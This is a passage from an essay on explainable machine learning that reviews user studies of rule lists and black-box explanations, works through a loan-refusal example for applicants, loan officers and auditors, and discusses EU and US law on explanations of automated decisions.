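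The second experiment is more worrying because much of the extra trust was probably misplaced. Van der Waa and colleagues reported how much advice people followed but not how much of it was wrong, though we can partly work this out. Each decision had two options, so following good advice was correct and following bad advice was an error. If a person follows six more pieces of advice but makes the same number of correct decisions, three of the six must have been wrong. People with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

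This result is weaker for rules than for examples. The difference between the rule group and the group without explanations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one person who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The experiments also don't show that a complete rule list would fail. Participants saw one rule at a time and had to piece together the rest from memory, whereas a reader with all six rules on one page could have looked up the answer. Several participants said they wanted to know the reasons for the rules, which would also have made the rules easier to remember.

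*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether readable models are easier to use than black boxes in two areas of public policy. In the study, 168 people who worked in education used models that predict which students will fail, and 168 who worked in property used models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Everyone used one readable model, either a small decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the forest with a chart from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, then name the attribute that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall.

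The readable models and the black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. The tree did worst on the second task. In the housing survey, only 20 of the 76 people who saw the tree named the house's grade, the answer most people gave with each of the other models. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to choose the attribute at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch. A reader who assumes that the top rule of a list is the most important would make much the same mistake.

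These results give reason not to assume that a readable model will be easy to use, but they don't show that black boxes are equally understandable. Everyone received a summary of which attributes mattered most, and this gave readers of the black box the answer to the second task. Some participants also misunderstood that task and named the attribute that mattered most for the particular student or house they were looking at. The researchers didn't test rule lists, and each person made only one prediction per model.

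In a 2026 experiment with wine and mushrooms, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people more varied tasks and also found no format that was best for everything. Neither experiment involved decisions with real consequences. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations made people more confident but hardly affected the quality of their decisions. They also cite a study in which staff preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with no explanations. The fact that readers want an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it will help them.

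### One loan refusal and three readers

The same rule can be useful to one reader and useless to another. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over a ranking of influential attributes and believe they have explained their model. The people who have to make decisions with it may instead want to know whether they can trust the data, or how the prediction would change if they took some feasible action. A bank's loan decisions offer a simple example. Suppose the bank uses this list:

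| Order | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| If | a missed payment on record and debts over £5,000 | refuse |
| Else if | income at least £30,000 | approve |
| Else if | under 2 years at current address | refuse |
| Else | (default rule) | approve |

An applicant earns £28,000, has debts of £6,000 and has never missed a payment. She has lived at her address for 18 months, so the third rule applies and the bank refuses her.

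The applicant wants to know what to change. If the bank shows her only the rule that applied, she will think the problem is her address. That rule doesn't show her that she would also have got the loan with an income of £30,000. With that income, the bank would have approved her under the second rule before reaching the third.

A contrastive explanation, or "why not" answer, shows this difference. Van der Waa and colleagues explain that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, known as the foil. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the foil is approval, and the answer is that her income is below £30,000 and she has been at her address for under two years. If she asks instead why the bank approved her neighbour, who also earns £28,000, the answer might be only that the neighbour has been at their address longer.

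A nearest-change explanation, often called a counterfactual explanation, goes straight to what would have produced a different result. If x is the applicant's data, x′ is a changed version and f is the list's decision, the task is to find the x′ that

minimizes the distance between x and x′, provided that f(x′) = approve.

The applicant can get approval with £2,000 more income or six more months at her address. The bank's measure of distance determines which change is nearer. If £10,000 of income counts as much as 24 months at an address, the distances are 0.20 for income and 0.25 for the address, so income is nearer. If £5,000 counts as much as 24 months, the income distance rises to 0.40 and the address is nearer. Neither calculation accounts for what she can do. She may have no way to earn more, while the six months will pass anyway, so a bank would do better to show her both options.

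Applicants take a risk if they work out such changes from the applied rule alone. Suppose the applicant had also missed a payment. The bank would refuse her under the top rule, and she might sensibly pay off £1,000 of debt so that it no longer applied, but the bank would then refuse her under the third rule. Software can easily check for this, but people often get such changes wrong, as they did in the wine experiment.

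"Why not" answers are not always better. In a 2009 study by Lim and others, cited by Van der Waa and colleagues, people understood a system better when they learned why it had acted as it did than when they learned why it had not done something else. The applied rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who wants to learn how the list works, but the applicant has a narrower aim.

The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the refusal. What he needs most is the evidence behind the third rule and anything relevant that the list leaves out. Suppose that before the bank introduced the list, it lent to 400 people who would have reached this rule, and 80 of them (20%) defaulted. If the bank makes £600 on a loan that a customer repays and loses £4,000 on a default, the average result is

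0.8 × £600 − 0.2 × £4,000 = −£320.

Refusing is the sensible default, even though four in five of these people would have repaid. But suppose the officer knows that the applicant moved for a permanent job, and that only 8% of such borrowers default, according to the bank's records. Lending to them makes an average profit of £232, so he has a good reason to overrule the list. If he had only the rule "under 2 years at current address, refuse", he could see why she was refused but not how strong the case for refusing her was. Given the insulin results, showing him the rule by itself might make him more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

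The auditor has to decide whether the bank's policy is lawful. She can learn very little about that from a single refusal, so she needs the whole list and data about whom it affects. Suppose the third rule refuses 1,200 of 4,000 applicants under 35 (30%) and 600 of 6,000 older applicants (10%). No rule in the list uses age, but younger people move more often. Whether the difference is unlawful depends on the country and on how well the bank can justify the rule, so she would also want to know how many more defaults the bank would have without it. An applicant has no use for most of this information.

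### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

A nearest-change answer describes what would change the model's prediction, which may not change the real outcome. Earning £2,000 more would get the applicant approved and would probably also make her better able to repay. Waiting six months would also get her approved, even if her finances stayed the same.

The applicant may not mind, because she just wants the loan, but the bank should. Suppose that long-standing residents default 5% of the time because they tend to have secure jobs, and length of residence has no effect of its own. If 100 people with a 20% default rate wait until they qualify, the bank can expect about 20 defaults from them instead of five. The more applicants adapt to the rule, the less well it predicts whether they will repay.

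In medicine, the mistake can harm the reader. A rule list might predict a higher risk of stroke for patients who take blood-pressure medicine, because doctors prescribe it to people already at risk. If a patient stopped taking it, her predicted risk would fall but her actual risk would rise. Software that looks only for the smallest change might well suggest stopping the medicine, since that is easy to do and reliably alters the prediction.

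Giving safe advice about outcomes requires knowing what causes them, and a rule list doesn't contain that information. A hospital can at least separate prediction from advice, for example by writing "the list would have predicted a lower risk" instead of "you could lower your risk". It can also exclude changes that are impossible or dangerous, although someone with medical knowledge has to identify them.

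### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and judges have had to decide what counts as an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had treated her as uncreditworthy.

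The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. In the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court summarizes the requirement as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision.

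The judgment has fairly clear implications for rule lists, although it wasn't about them. A bank that sent an applicant a list of 200 rules would probably fail the test, even if every rule were accurate and written in plain English. The four-line list might well pass, especially if the bank marked which rules had failed and which had applied. The court also accepted that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a nearest-change answer.

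The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by buying scores from another firm. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court had already held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may not apply if a loan officer actually weighs each case himself.

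The United States addresses the problem through credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long required more than a statement that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Regulators can revise the regulation and its official commentary more easily than Congress can change the Act, so lenders need to check the current text.

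A reason can be specific without being useful. The commentary on Regulation B has allowed a lender to write just "length of residence", without explaining that the period was too short. The applicant would then know which part of her record to check for errors, but not that six more months would have been enough. The American duty is therefore closer to naming the decisive factor, while the European one is meant to help people understand a decision well enough to challenge it.

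### When a long, exact list is better

A longer explanation is sometimes more useful than a short one. An auditor or a developer may prefer a list that is exact, even if it is long and hard to read, because their work differs from a non-expert's and they can use software to do it. With a list of 200 rules, an auditor can search for every rule that mentions an address or postcode, check whether any combination of conditions singles out a protected group, and compare this year's version with last year's, without having to keep the whole list in her head.

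She could also test a black box on invented applicants, but tests can miss rare cases. If a discriminatory rule affects one applicant in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 applicants has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). She could find the rule by reading an exact list. The strange rules that would confuse an applicant can be the most valuable part of the list for a developer, as the asthma rule was for the pneumonia researchers.

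These advantages depend on the list being exact. If it only approximates another model, even one it matches in 98% of cases, the discriminatory rule could apply in the other 2% and be missing from the list. Even an exact list doesn't show an auditor how many people each rule affects or whether the bank entered their data correctly, so she still needs the records.

The Austrian case shows why someone needs the full detail even when the person affected doesn't. The Vienna court's appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to the woman's data, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. Most applicants could do little with this information. But what the woman had been told appeared to contradict the real assessment, and nobody could establish this from a short explanation alone. A bank could tell the applicant which two changes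 would have led to approval, and give the auditor the complete rule list to check that they would have.
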